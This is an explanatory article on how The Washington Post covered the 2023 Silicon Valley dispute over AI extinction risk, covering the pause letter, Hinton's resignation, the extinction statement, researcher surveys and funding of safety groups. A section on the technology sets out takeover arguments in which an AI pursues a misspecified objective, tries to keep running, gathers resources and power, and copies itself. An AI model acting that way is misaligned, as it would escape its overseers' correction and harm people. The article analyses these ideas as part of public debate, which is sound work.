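# The Washington Post's coverage of the AI doom debate in Silicon Valley

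## The events of 2023 and the articles that reported them

Between March and July 2023, The Washington Post published several articles about a dispute in the technology industry over whether artificial intelligence (AI) could one day wipe out humanity, and whether anyone should be spending time on the question. The central article is Gerrit De Vynck's *The debate over whether AI will destroy us is dividing Silicon Valley*, published on 20 May. De Vynck, Nitasha Tiku and their colleagues wrote the others, and other newspapers and websites reprinted most of them.

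The immediate cause of the 2023 debate was ChatGPT, a chatbot that the San Francisco company OpenAI released in November 2022. It could hold a conversation, summarise a text and write computer code, and it ran on a large language model, a program that learns from enormous amounts of text to predict the next word. Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, and Google released rival chatbots early in 2023, and in March OpenAI released GPT-4, a more capable successor. People had worried for decades that machines would become more intelligent than humans, but mostly in science fiction, on online forums and in a few small nonprofits. Now anybody could talk to a machine that seemed to understand, and some of the scientists who had developed the underlying methods began to say publicly that they were frightened.

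The articles repeatedly discuss two kinds of danger. Existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. Present harms are the damage AI already does or soon could do, such as biased decisions, false information, surveillance and lost jobs. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a much looser term. It usually means AI that matches humans across most intellectual work, but the Post did not settle on one definition. De Vynck described it as AI "as capable of thinking for themselves as humans are", while the paper's April guide to the industry's factions defined it as AI that is as smart and capable as a human. A program might do most office work as well as a person without really thinking for itself, so two people could agree on everything GPT-4 did and still disagree about whether AGI was near.

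These are the main articles, in order of date:

- 29 March: a report on the pause letter, in which technologists and academics asked AI labs to stop training their most powerful systems for a time. Prasashan, a news site, carries the text without a reporter's name.
- April: a guide to the industry's rival factions, their beliefs and their funders, also without a byline in the reprint, ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia* (2023).
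- 2 May: Victoria Bisset's *AI pioneer quits Google to warn humanity of the tech's existential threat* (2023), on the departure of the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton.
- 20 May: De Vynck's article on the split in Silicon Valley, which came out days after OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had testified in Congress.
- 30 May: a report on the extinction statement, a one-sentence warning from several hundred researchers and executives. The Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind the statement, credits the article to Pranshu Verma (2023), as *AI poses 'Risk of Extinction', say experts*.
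- 5 July: Tiku's report on student groups at Stanford and other universities that train people to work against rogue AI, which Anchorage Daily News (2023) reprinted.
- 25 July: De Vynck's report on a Senate hearing, *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons* (2023).

### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2014 to study existential risks, released its open letter on Wednesday 29 March, although its own page, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), is dated 22 March. The signatories called on all AI labs to stop, for at least six months, "the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4". Training is the long, expensive computation in which a model learns from its data. The labs could therefore keep selling and improving their existing systems while holding off on building bigger ones. The signatories wanted the pause to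 be public and verifiable and to cover every important developer, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly.

During the six-month pause, labs and outside experts were to write shared safety protocols, with independent auditors to check them, so that any system that followed the protocols would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories also asked for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on AI-made content, legal liability for harm and public money for safety research. They quoted OpenAI's recent statement that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and replied, "That point is now."

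The letter combined existential risk with present harms, placing questions about propaganda and automated jobs beside one about nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". In *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, Kahn (2023) pointed out a practical problem the day the letter was published: nobody had defined the "power" of a model or explained how verification would work. Power had tended to correlate with a model's size and the number of chips needed to train it, but without a threshold a lab could hardly know whether the ban covered its next model.

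Kahn counted more than 1,100 signatories at the start. By 20 May De Vynck was reporting 27,000, and the institute's page now shows 31,810. The best-known signatory was Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, who had helped found OpenAI and since broken with it. Others included Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize; Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a widely used AI textbook; Steve Wozniak, Apple's cofounder; and Emad Mostaque, the chief executive of the image-generation company Stability AI.

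Most of the people who could have paused AI development did not sign the letter. Altman told reporters and others that he agreed with parts of it but that it lacked "technical nuance" and was the wrong way to regulate AI. Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora and was building his own model, also declined, and told De Vynck that there was a "variety of different motivations" behind the proposal. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, spoke more openly about the difficulty of pausing. *Google CEO won’t commit to pausing A.I. development after experts warn* (Mollman, 2023) reported a podcast interview in which the hosts asked why he could not simply email Google's engineers and tell them to stop. Pichai replied, "But if others aren't doing that, so what does that mean?" and added that no pause could work without governments.

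Others rejected the idea of a pause. Andrew Ng, a prominent machine-learning researcher, called it "a terrible idea" that would hold up useful work in health care and education. Hinton, who would soon become the most famous person warning about AI, also thought a pause made no sense, because the research would then happen in China. Researchers who study present harms objected for different reasons. Timnit Gebru, a former leader of Google's AI ethics team, did not sign. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported that some academics whose work the letter cited did not want to be associated with it. The letter's first citation was a paper that Gebru wrote with three colleagues, and all four soon published a reply attacking the letter.

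The Post's own report of 29 March gave the letter's basic request in its first sentence but did not mention six months until the eighth paragraph. Before that, it reported that no senior executive of OpenAI or the Big Tech companies had signed, that Gebru had not signed either, and that the institute's donors included Musk, the Skype founder Jaan Tallinn and the cryptocurrency creator Vitalik Buterin. The report raised these doubts before describing most of the letter's contents, whereas Kahn's Fortune article went through the demands first and put the objections at the end.

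No leading lab announced such a pause, and no government imposed a moratorium. Mollman's *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause* (2023) reports that Musk had never expected one and told a technology conference in France on 16 June that he had signed "for the record". De Vynck had reported in May that Musk was buying the computing equipment for a new AI company. That doesn't make the warning insincere, since a person can want everyone to stop and still refuse to stop alone. Pichai had raised this same difficulty.

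The difficulty remained more than three years later, when Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described an industry in which many leading figures thought a slowdown might soon be necessary but no single lab could risk starting one. The requests have changed, though. In July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, signed a letter asking Washington to support an international effort to build the means of slowing AI development later. As The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* stressed, they did not ask anyone to stop now. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter, whereas in 2023 Anthropic's spokesperson had only called it "helpful" that people were starting to debate such things.

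### Hinton leaves Google

Hinton's resignation from Google became public on 1 May in an interview with The New York Times, and the Post published Bisset's article the next day. Hinton, who was 75, had been a vice president at Google and had shared a Turing Award with Bengio and Yann LeCun for work on neural networks, the method behind the chatbots. Journalists often called him the "godfather of AI".

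According to the Post's headline, Hinton quit to warn humanity, which is roughly what he said himself. He wrote on Twitter that he left so that he could "talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this impacts Google", and denied leaving in order to criticise the company, which he said "has acted very responsibly". The German broadcaster DW reported both remarks. Sara Brown, writing for the MIT Sloan School of Management, reported that Hinton also cited his age and a change of mind about how digital intelligence compares with human intelligence.

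Hinton's resignation made the warnings harder to dismiss as self-interest, though it did not show that he was right. Apart from Bengio, the most famous signatories of the March letter were businesspeople, and a sceptic could attribute their concern to rivalry with OpenAI. Hinton was a retired scientist who praised his former employer when he left.

### The extinction statement

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published a 22-word statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." It contains no demand, no deadline and no account of how AI might cause extinction, so an executive could sign it and continue training larger models.

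The Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, deliberately kept the statement to a single sentence, which he told the Post would keep the core message from getting lost. He explained further to The New York Times in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) that he wanted to unite experts who shared a general concern but disagreed about the particular dangers and remedies, and that a "menu of 30 potential interventions" would have diluted the message. The short statement worked, but it left open what any of the signatories would do.

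More than 350 people signed the statement. The Post's report, which also ran as The Spokesman-Review's *AI poses ‘risk of extinction’ on par with nukes, tech leaders say* (2023), listed Altman among the signatories, along with 38 employees of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. It also named DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, another senior Google executive, James Manyika, and two of Microsoft's senior technologists, Kevin Scott and Eric Horvitz. The Post noted that Pichai of Google and Satya Nadella of Microsoft, whom it described as the field's two most powerful corporate leaders, had not signed. The article gave no reason for their absence, and it would be a mistake to read much into it, since Pichai had said in March that human extinction lay within the "spectrum of possibilities".

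The report also quoted an objection from Tim Wu, a former White House technology adviser, who said that AI was already doing clear harm, that somebody should act on it, and that these harms were not "yet shown to be like nuclear technology". The Post placed this near the end as an answer to the statement's nuclear comparison. But Wu had given the interview the week before, when the statement was not yet public, so he can only have been addressing the comparison in general. Altman had drawn a similar comparison in a recent blog post, which proposed an international body for AI like the one that oversees nuclear technology. Wu's point is a stronger objection to the view that AI has been shown to be as dangerous as nuclear weapons than to the statement, which says only that the risk deserves a similar priority.

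Both newspapers blurred that distinction. The Post's headline said AI posed a risk "on par with nukes" and left out pandemics, while Kevin Roose's first sentence in the Times put the threat "on a par with pandemics and nuclear wars". Roose wrote that a group of industry leaders had warned that the technology they were building "might one day pose" an existential threat. The Post's first sentence reported that hundreds of scientists and executives had warned that AI "poses" such a threat, and described their letter as the latest in "a growing chorus of alarms raised by the very people creating the technology". The Times's opening was more cautious, though its headline also used "poses". The Post gave more of a sense that alarm had been building since March.

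Further down in the articles, the choice of names matters more. Roose reported that Hinton and Bengio had signed but that LeCun, who led AI research at Meta and had shared a Turing Award with them, had not. The Post mentioned none of the three, which is odd because it had covered Hinton's resignation four weeks earlier. It also left out Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Instead, it described a division inside the companies, where senior technologists had signed and the two chief executives had not.

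The Post was also more critical of the companies' motives than Roose was. Roose's sceptics thought the technology was too immature to threaten anyone's existence, whereas the Post's argued that companies profit when people overestimate the power of their products, and that talk of distant dangers can help them pre-empt rules on nearer ones. The article raised the apparent hypocrisy of warning about AI while racing to build it, then gave Altman's defence that releasing early versions lets society learn while the systems are still weak. Goudarzi (2023), in a third report that day for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, went further and asked why companies would release a technology they feared so much.

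The Post's article on the extinction statement contained two inaccurate descriptions. It said that the March signatories wanted a pause "until regulation could be put into place", but they had asked for a pause of at least six months and tied it to safety protocols. It also described the doomsday fear as one in which the technology "grows sentient" and tries to destroy people. The statement does not mention sentience, and the usual argument does not depend on it, because a system that pursued the wrong goal competently enough would be dangerous whether or not it felt anything. Tiku's Stanford article explained this correctly five weeks later.

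## How the Post set the warnings against the doubts

De Vynck began the 20 May article with Altman's testimony to Congress that week. Altman had warned of disinformation and manipulation, called for regulation and said that AI could "cause significant harm to the world". Those are mostly present harms, but De Vynck used them to introduce the belief that machines could "suddenly surpass human-level intelligence and decide to destroy mankind". The next paragraphs reported that many researchers and engineers thought worrying about killer AI distracted people from real problems, including the ones Altman had described to Congress.

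The Post also gave the two sides different kinds of authority. It described the worried as "some of the most well-respected scientists in the field" and the doubters as "many researchers and engineers", so readers had to weigh prestige against numbers. It cited Hinton first, who said smarter-than-human AI could arrive in five to 20 years, though he had once expected it to take 30 to 100. Big Tech workers then said anonymously that many of the engineers closest to the technology saw no need to worry about an AI takeover right now. Sara Hooker, who directed the research lab of the AI start-up Cohere, said that far more active researchers were "centered on current risk than on existential risk". The Post spent a full paragraph on current risks: racist and sexist training data, the dominance of English, invented facts and threats to professions. It gave existential risks one sentence, about a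 future in which AI might harm humans or "even somehow take control of our institutions and societies".

The Post never fully explained that "somehow." Anthony Aguirre, the head of the Future of Life Institute, came closest when he said that AI that reasons better than humans will try to take control of itself, but the Post didn't explain why a machine would do so. The text around his remarks was mostly about the pause letter and who had or had not signed it.

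The longest criticism came from Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell, Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major, who in 2020 had written a paper describing language models as "stochastic parrots". In their reply to the pause letter, they warned against being distracted by "a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse". De Vynck then returned to Hooker and recalled Blake Lemoine, a researcher whom Google fired in 2022 after he told the Post that the company's LaMDA model was sentient. The article finished with a March 2023 paper in which Microsoft researchers reported "sparks of AGI" in GPT-4. Its last lines are about how hard it is to define intelligence, not whether AI will destroy us.

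The table sorts everyone whose views the article reported, by position and by how their words reached the Post.

| Position | Named, no other outlet credited | Unnamed | From a hearing, another outlet or a document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried | Hinton; Aguirre | None | Musk (CNBC) |
| Doubtful | Hooker | Big Tech workers; critics who call the models "auto-complete on steroids"; sceptics of Microsoft's motives | Gebru, Mitchell, Bender and McMillan-Major (their paper and letter) |
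| Between, or on another question | D'Angelo | None | Altman (Congress); Pichai (*60 Minutes*); Microsoft researchers (their paper); Lemoine (an earlier Post interview); Google (an earlier statement) |

The Post names every worried person but attributes the doubts of working engineers almost entirely to anonymous sources. Anonymity was reasonable, since the workers were describing internal discussions. However, De Vynck did not report how many of them there were or which companies they worked for, so it is hard to judge the phrase "many of the engineers." Their view also does not really contradict Hinton's, because he was talking about a time at least five years away and they were talking about the present.

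The article leaves out some important people. Bengio appears only as a signatory of the pause letter and is not quoted. LeCun does not appear, nor does Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for many years that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) gives an idea of the range of views that the article missed. It contrasts LeCun, who puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at effectively zero, with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts it at 99%. LeCun's absence matters more than Yudkowsky's, because including a third Turing Award winner, on the other side, would have shown readers that the most prestigious researchers were divided too.

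### How the Post explained the technology

In the article's technical passage, De Vynck mistakenly wrote that large language models learned from "trillions of photos and sentences" and could "conjure images and text". The language models of that period learned mainly from text and produced text. The well-known image generators, such as Stability AI's, were separate programs, mostly diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture is left. The mistake undermines one of the article's best examples, GPT-4's ability to draw a unicorn. The Microsoft researchers found this striking because the model had learned about the visual world from "just the text it was trained on", not from millions of photographs.

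Gebru and her colleagues described language models as "stochastic parrots," arguing that they predict the next word from probabilities without any concept of what they are saying. That was a fair account of how the models of 2020 learned. The critics who called them "auto-complete on steroids" also implied a limit on what such programs could ever do, and later models have exceeded it.

Mathematics is the clearest test. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues asked researchers in late 2023 when AI would be able to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar reward. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance within 27 years, or by around 2050. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize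 problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. The Riemann hypothesis, one of these problems, was proved with AI in November 2026. In the same month, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s about the limits of efficient calculation. Scott Aaronson reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) that both come with versions for Lean, a program that checks proofs line by line and so catches missing steps that fluent wording could hide.

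The proofs don't show whether the systems understand what they write, and they don't refute the warning in "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" that people see minds in machines that merely talk well. But a system can be dangerous without having a mind in that sense. The Post's article on the extinction statement suggested that it needs one, and De Vynck had already encouraged the same view by remarking, just before returning to Hinton, that Lemoine's views no longer seemed so out of place. Lemoine thought that a program had feelings, which is a different claim from Hinton's that programs might soon outthink people.

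Stuart Russell's version of the argument, which researchers were asked to assess in AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), concerns "simply the ability to make high-quality decisions", not consciousness. People give a system an objective that leaves out something they care about. The outcome depends on *n* variables, but the objective includes only *k* of them, with *k* smaller than *n*. A system that optimises hard will often push the remaining variables to extreme values, because nothing in its objective counts against doing so. For example, an AI told to maximise a factory's output, with no mention of the river beside it, might poison the fish even though it doesn't hate them.

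Russell adds that a capable system will try to keep running and to acquire resources, since both help with almost any task. Hinton made a similar point in *The godfather of AI*, Lazarus's (2023) interview with him for The Spectator. He gave the example of a baby who drops a spoon so that its mother will pick it up. The baby is learning to control her, and control makes other goals easier to reach. Hinton expected people to let AI systems set their own sub-goals, because that makes them efficient, and thought "get more power" would be among the first. He also suggested that if several such systems existed, the one that made the most copies of itself would displace the others. This last step is weaker, since it assumes that people let the systems copy themselves freely. A sceptic can dispute that assumption, or doubt that machines will become competent enough, without discussing whether machines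 feel anything.

### What AI researchers believe

Hooker said that more researchers are "centered on" current risk, which could mean that they work on it or that it worries them most. Neither shows how likely they think a catastrophe is. A researcher can work full-time on biased hiring software and still believe AI has a one-in-ten chance of ending humanity.

When De Vynck was writing, the best-known evidence on the probability of AI doom was a 2022 survey by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. It contacted about 4,271 authors from two machine-learning conferences and received 738 responses (17%). Some respondents estimated the chance of future AI advances "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and their median answer was 5%. Another 162 gave a median of 10% for the chance that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause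 the same outcome. It is odd that the second figure is higher, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI advances could cause extinction. AI Impacts suggested that the difference might be random noise, or that respondents had found the more specific story more plausible.

The larger survey by Grace and colleagues drew 2,778 respondents from six publication venues, a response rate of 15%. The same two questions received 1,321 and 661 answers, and the medians were again 5% and 10%. The averages were much higher, at 16.2% and 19.4%, because a minority gave very large numbers. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* described the headlines that followed as variations on the claim that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. That wording makes a median sound like a shared opinion, but in 2022 a quarter of respondents had given an "extremely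 bad" outcome no chance, while nearly half had given it at least 10%.

These numbers also probably depend on how the questions were worded. Grace and colleagues found that the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every *task* by 2047, but didn't give the same chance of machines being able to take over every *occupation* until 2116. The two events are nearly the same, so much of the 69-year gap probably comes from the wording. Self-selection is another problem, although there is little evidence for its most obvious form. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that researchers with more than 1,000 citations were less likely to take part, but those who did were about as likely as everyone else to give an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

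*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) instead used an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" In the summer of 2024, the team, based at University College London, invited 99,516 people who had written AI papers. It reported a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey, and analysed 4,260 responses, about 4% of the number invited. Only 3.4% of answers named existential risk, fewer than named malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) or jobs (7.1%). Another 4.0% named alignment and control, meaning whether AI does what people want, which the team counted separately. Even together these are a small minority, so Hooker was probably right about what most researchers focus on.

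O'Donovan and colleagues criticise AI Impacts for treating researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and for a question that hides how varied and uncertain their views are. The criticism is fair, but asking researchers for their single greatest worry also hides some of what they think. Somebody who gives extinction a 5% chance may well name misinformation, which is already here. In the 2023 survey, 86% of those asked thought that false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 57.8% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. The two surveys are therefore compatible, and they don't support the impression a reader could easily take from Hooker and the anonymous engineers that most researchers dismiss the danger.

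Knowledge of the arguments may also affect the answers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports that many AI experts had little exposure to the core ideas of AI safety, and Grace and colleagues noticed that people who had thought more about AI risks tended to give higher estimates. The arguments may persuade people who study them, or people who are already frightened may be more likely to study them.

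For a more recent study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated a mix of 24 present and catastrophic risks over three rounds in late 2025. They expected the most severe harms of the next five years to come from dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, concentrated power, and false information, and judged every risk more than 5% likely to cause catastrophic outcomes. The experts were chosen rather than sampled from the whole field, so the results don't show what a typical researcher thinks. Still, they named both false information and weapons as sources of the most severe harms, which fits badly with the two opposing camps in the 2023 article.

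### The July hearing and its forecasts

By 25 July the doubters had almost disappeared from the Post's coverage. De Vynck's report on that day's Senate hearing, which the Press Herald reprinted, featured three experts, Bengio, Russell and Amodei, all of whom had signed the extinction statement. It attributed the doubts to unnamed "skeptics" and "other prominent AI leaders". The only named critic, Senator Josh Hawley, was worried instead that companies such as Microsoft and Google would gain a monopoly over AI. In the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), Hawley called a world in which "one or two or three corporations" control AI "the true nightmare". The transcript also shows that the first question to the witnesses was about threats to elections, a subject the Post's article left out.

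Bengio's change of mind was the article's main evidence that the danger had come closer. The Post reported that he and others had moved their estimates for "supersmart" AI from decades to "potentially just a few years". In the transcript, Bengio was talking about human-level intelligence. He said that researchers who had once thought it decades or even centuries away now believed it could come "within a few years or decades", but the Post left out the longer estimate. Bengio found the shorter possibility, "say, 5 years", really worrisome.

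Hinton also gave fuller reasons for changing his mind than the Post reported. De Vynck wrote that Hinton had asked the latest models complex questions which seemed to require understanding. Hinton told Lazarus that a Google model called PaLM had shocked him by explaining why a joke was funny. He also said that digital systems have an advantage no brain can match, because when one copy learns something, all the others can have it at once. When pressed for the probability of disaster, he said that with two alternatives and very little understanding "you should say 50 per cent", but admitted that this was sloppy. With three alternatives, such as extinction, permanent loss of control and survival, the same rule would give each a third.

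Hinton's forecast of five to 20 years runs from 2028 to 2043, so nobody can judge it yet. He was more alarmed than most of his colleagues, but not wildly so, since the combined forecast in the 2023 survey was a 10% chance that machines would beat people at every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The mathematical proofs of 2026 arrived far sooner than that survey's respondents expected, which is some reason to take the early part of Hinton's range seriously. The proofs are weaker evidence about physical work, which takes more than reasoning.

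The Post reported Amodei's prediction that malicious actors could use AI to help develop bioweapons within two or three years, a period that ended in July 2026. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) forecast a "substantial risk" that AI systems would by then be able to supply all the missing steps in making such weapons, "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place". The Post left out that condition, though Amodei also left it out when he spoke at the hearing. He classed the danger as medium-term, separate from the long-term risk of AI escaping control, but the article conflated the two.

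The evidence since then is mixed. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues ran a randomised laboratory trial with 153 novices. Help from the AI models of mid-2025, two years after the hearing, made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. That counts against the early end of Amodei's forecast, at least for beginners. Near the late end of the forecast, in *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), Anthropic treated that model as having reached the lower of the company's two risk thresholds, which covers existing chemical and biological weapons. This is a company's judgement about its own product, and it does not show that anybody has built a weapon with AI. The trial used older models and untrained people, so it cannot rule out that Opus 5.5 would help somebody with laboratory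 experience.

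## What the Post reported about camps, money and motives

About five weeks before De Vynck described Silicon Valley as split in two, the Post published a guide that divided it into four factions. The guide, which ITPro Today dates to 12 April 2023, covered what each faction argues, who is behind it and how much influence it has. The AI safety camp has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per unit of money or effort. Some of its members are longtermists, who also count the interests of people who might live millions of years from now. "Doomer" is a label, often dismissive, for someone who thinks advanced AI will probably kill everyone. The Post's main example was Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

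| Camp | Argument | Who is behind it | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | AI must obey its programmers' intentions and not seek power | Donors close to effective altruism, such as Open Philanthropy and, until it collapsed, the FTX Future Fund | Staff inside the top labs; studies such as the 2022 survey of AI researchers |
| AGI believers | AGI is within reach and would bring huge benefits | OpenAI, DeepMind and wealthy technology investors | The heads of Microsoft and Google now discuss AGI in interviews |
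| Doomers | A sufficiently powerful AI will wipe out human life | Yudkowsky and MIRI, with money from Peter Thiel, Open Philanthropy and Vitalik Buterin | Yudkowsky's ideas reached Stuart Russell and Sam Altman |
| AI ethicists | AI already does harm, and talk of apocalypse overstates its abilities | Timnit Gebru, her co-authors and many underfunded junior scholars | Companies were laying off ethics teams, but policymakers were listening |

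Thiel, a technology investor, gave MIRI $1.6 million in its early years, and the Post's guide mentioned the gift under both the doomers and the AGI believers. The gift belonged under both because Yudkowsky, despite his fear of AGI, also introduced Thiel to DeepMind, one of the first labs trying to build it. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that the Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz helped to start, later gave MIRI about $14.8 million in five grants between 2016 and 2020, roughly nine times Thiel's gift. The Post had introduced the foundation as a backer of the AI safety camp.

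The Post had promised to explain the factions' "financial incentives", but it named no donors to the ethicists and left out the billions of dollars Microsoft had invested in OpenAI. A reader who added up the guide's figures would conclude that most of the money in the debate backed the people giving the warnings, when far more of it backed the people building the systems.

The Post admitted that the groups "can be fairly fluid", and several important people don't fit them. Altman ran a company whose stated purpose was to build AGI, and the guide quoted his view that stopping its development forever was neither possible nor desirable. Seven weeks later he signed the extinction statement, as Roose reported. He had also tweeted that Yudkowsky, who wants AGI stopped, might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for accelerating it. The guide doesn't mention Bengio, who shared the AI safety camp's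 fears but had made his name in neural networks, well outside effective altruism. He had asked for a six-month pause, far less than the worldwide shutdown Yudkowsky wanted.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen is even harder to assign to a camp. In an essay of 6 June, he attacked much of the industry's work on AI safety. Axios' *Silicon Valley's contemporary divides* (2023) contrasted the essay with the cautious language of OpenAI and Anthropic. Tiku's Stanford article put him with Gebru among the sceptics of extinction talk. But Gebru had told the European Parliament that AI should develop more slowly, while Andreessen worried that fear would slow it down.

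These people are hard to sort because the Post's labels mix two questions in the debate: whether AI might cause human extinction, and whether to slow its development. Yudkowsky and Bengio answer yes to both, though they want very different kinds of slowdown. Altman in 2023 thought the danger was real but kept building AI. Gebru wanted a slower pace but didn't believe in the extinction scenario, and Andreessen rejected both the scenario and a slowdown.

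Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023), published 12 days before the Post's guide, grouped worries rather than people. Its five headings were killer robots, job loss, bias, privacy and national security, and one person can hold several of these worries. The article was also more exact than the Post about Yudkowsky, who had written in Time about destroying "a rogue datacenter by airstrike" to enforce an international ban. The Post described this as American air strikes on foreign data centres. Semafor's Louise Matsakis argued that the most extreme warnings came from a small group, many of them from one "well-monied subculture", effective altruism. That was a reasonable description of the early funding, which included Musk's $10 million gift to the Future of Life Institute in 2015. But it already fit Bengio poorly, and it became less convincing when Hinton spoke up a month later.

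### The money behind the student groups

Tiku's article of 5 July covered effective altruists' funding at universities. According to the text reprinted by the Anchorage Daily News, Open Philanthropy had spent almost $500 million on developing a pool of people to work against rogue AI. AI safety groups had started on about 20 campuses in the United States and Europe within 18 months, and many of their leaders held a new Open Philanthropy fellowship. An undergraduate leader could receive up to $80,000 a year, plus $14,500 for health insurance, and the group could receive up to $100,000 for expenses.

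Tiku's main example was Gabriel Mukobi, a 23-year-old Stanford graduate who had worked on animal welfare before he joined the university's effective altruism club. In 2022 he announced a group called Stanford AI Alignment, with a plan to "funnel" the most promising students towards work in the field. He wrote that the group would avoid "targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors" to protect its reputation. His email advertising a for-credit seminar on AI safety mentioned human extinction but not effective altruism or longtermism. About 100 students had completed the group's discussion courses by the summer. When she told him that some people found the movement cultish, he said he understood the concern.

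Mukobi's plan is better evidence of a closed circle than the size of the grants is. Paul Edwards, a Stanford fellow who had studied nuclear war and climate change for decades, told Tiku that the movement's online forums worked as a kind of peer review, with authors revising their posts after comments. He liked the writing, but said that "the academic world is being cut out". A student who learns the arguments mainly from people who already accept them may never hear the best objections, though the arguments could still be right.

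Edwards and Steve Luby, a professor of medicine, also show how little you can infer about someone's opinions from a grant. They had taught a class on human extinction together since 2018, and Open Philanthropy gave them more than $1.5 million to start the Stanford Existential Risk Initiative. Luby seemed to find the arguments about AI persuasive, and said nobody had to "drink the EA Kool-Aid" to be concerned. Edwards, however, dismissed the idea that AI could seize enough computers to end humanity, because there were "too many humans in the loop" and he expected there would be for another two or three decades. He still thought climate change was the bigger threat, though ChatGPT had convinced him that AI safety deserved some attention.

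Gebru complained in the article that the movement had "hijacked" the conversation, an objection more about attention than funding. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, replied that the foundation had chosen these risks because others were neglecting them as too speculative. He compared them to pandemics, which had also seemed theoretical until the coronavirus. Some speculative dangers do turn out to be real, but plenty never have, so we can't tell from the comparison whether the danger from AI will.

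After publication, an Open Philanthropy employee thanked Tiku online for letting the foundation respond to some points in advance, but qualified her figures. The employee said the total of nearly half a billion dollars was accurate for eight years of spending on AI if it included part of the foundation's work on effective altruism and existential risk. Less than 5% of that, or under $25 million, had gone to student groups and courses. The $80,000 was for someone who took a year off to organise full-time in an expensive city, and most organisers got much less. The article gave a maximum of $100,000 for group expenses, but one group's typical budget was about $7,500, mostly for food, books and an annual retreat.

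Tiku's numbers were correct, but she presented them in a misleading way. She listed think tanks, prizes and research funding among what the half billion had paid for, but the sentence before was about philanthropists "recruiting an army of elite college students", so a reader could easily assume that most of the money had gone to the students.

Other effective altruists disagreed about the article's tone. One thought it fairly supportive, and another thought it leaned against them, pointing to phrases such as "purely hypothetical risk". The second reader also noticed that the dates didn't fit when Tiku cited a 2016 blog post in which Open Philanthropy's Holden Karnofsky explained the decision to prioritise AI. Tiku identified him as someone whose wife and brother-in-law had co-founded Anthropic, but Anthropic did not exist until 2021. The family tie therefore can't explain the 2016 decision,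 though it is a conflict of interest for his later ones.

### Do companies profit from fear?

The Post's article on the extinction statement mentioned the charge that such warnings are good for business. Other critics made the same charge in two forms, one about marketing and one about regulation.

In March 2023, the columnist Brian Merchant argued that for somebody in Altman's position, "apocalyptic doomsaying about the terrifying power of AI serves your marketing ...". The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) repeated the argument when the extinction statement came out. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* applied it to an essay in which Altman called the transition to superintelligence "perhaps the most important – and hopeful, and scary – project in human history". Such a sentence could impress a customer or an investor, because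 a company selling intelligence can make the danger sound like proof of quality.

The technology writer Alex Kantrowitz made the argument about regulation in remarks that the Los Angeles Times also reported. He called the Center for AI Safety's funding opaque and speculated that its campaign might be connected to executives' calls for regulation. Facebook and other social media companies had also asked for regulation, and then got a say when politicians wrote the laws. In Salon's *Is AI really a threat on par with nuclear war?* (2023), the journalist Natasha Lomas noted that the statement asked policymakers to reduce risks without asking OpenAI to pause, which might have made the company lose its lead.

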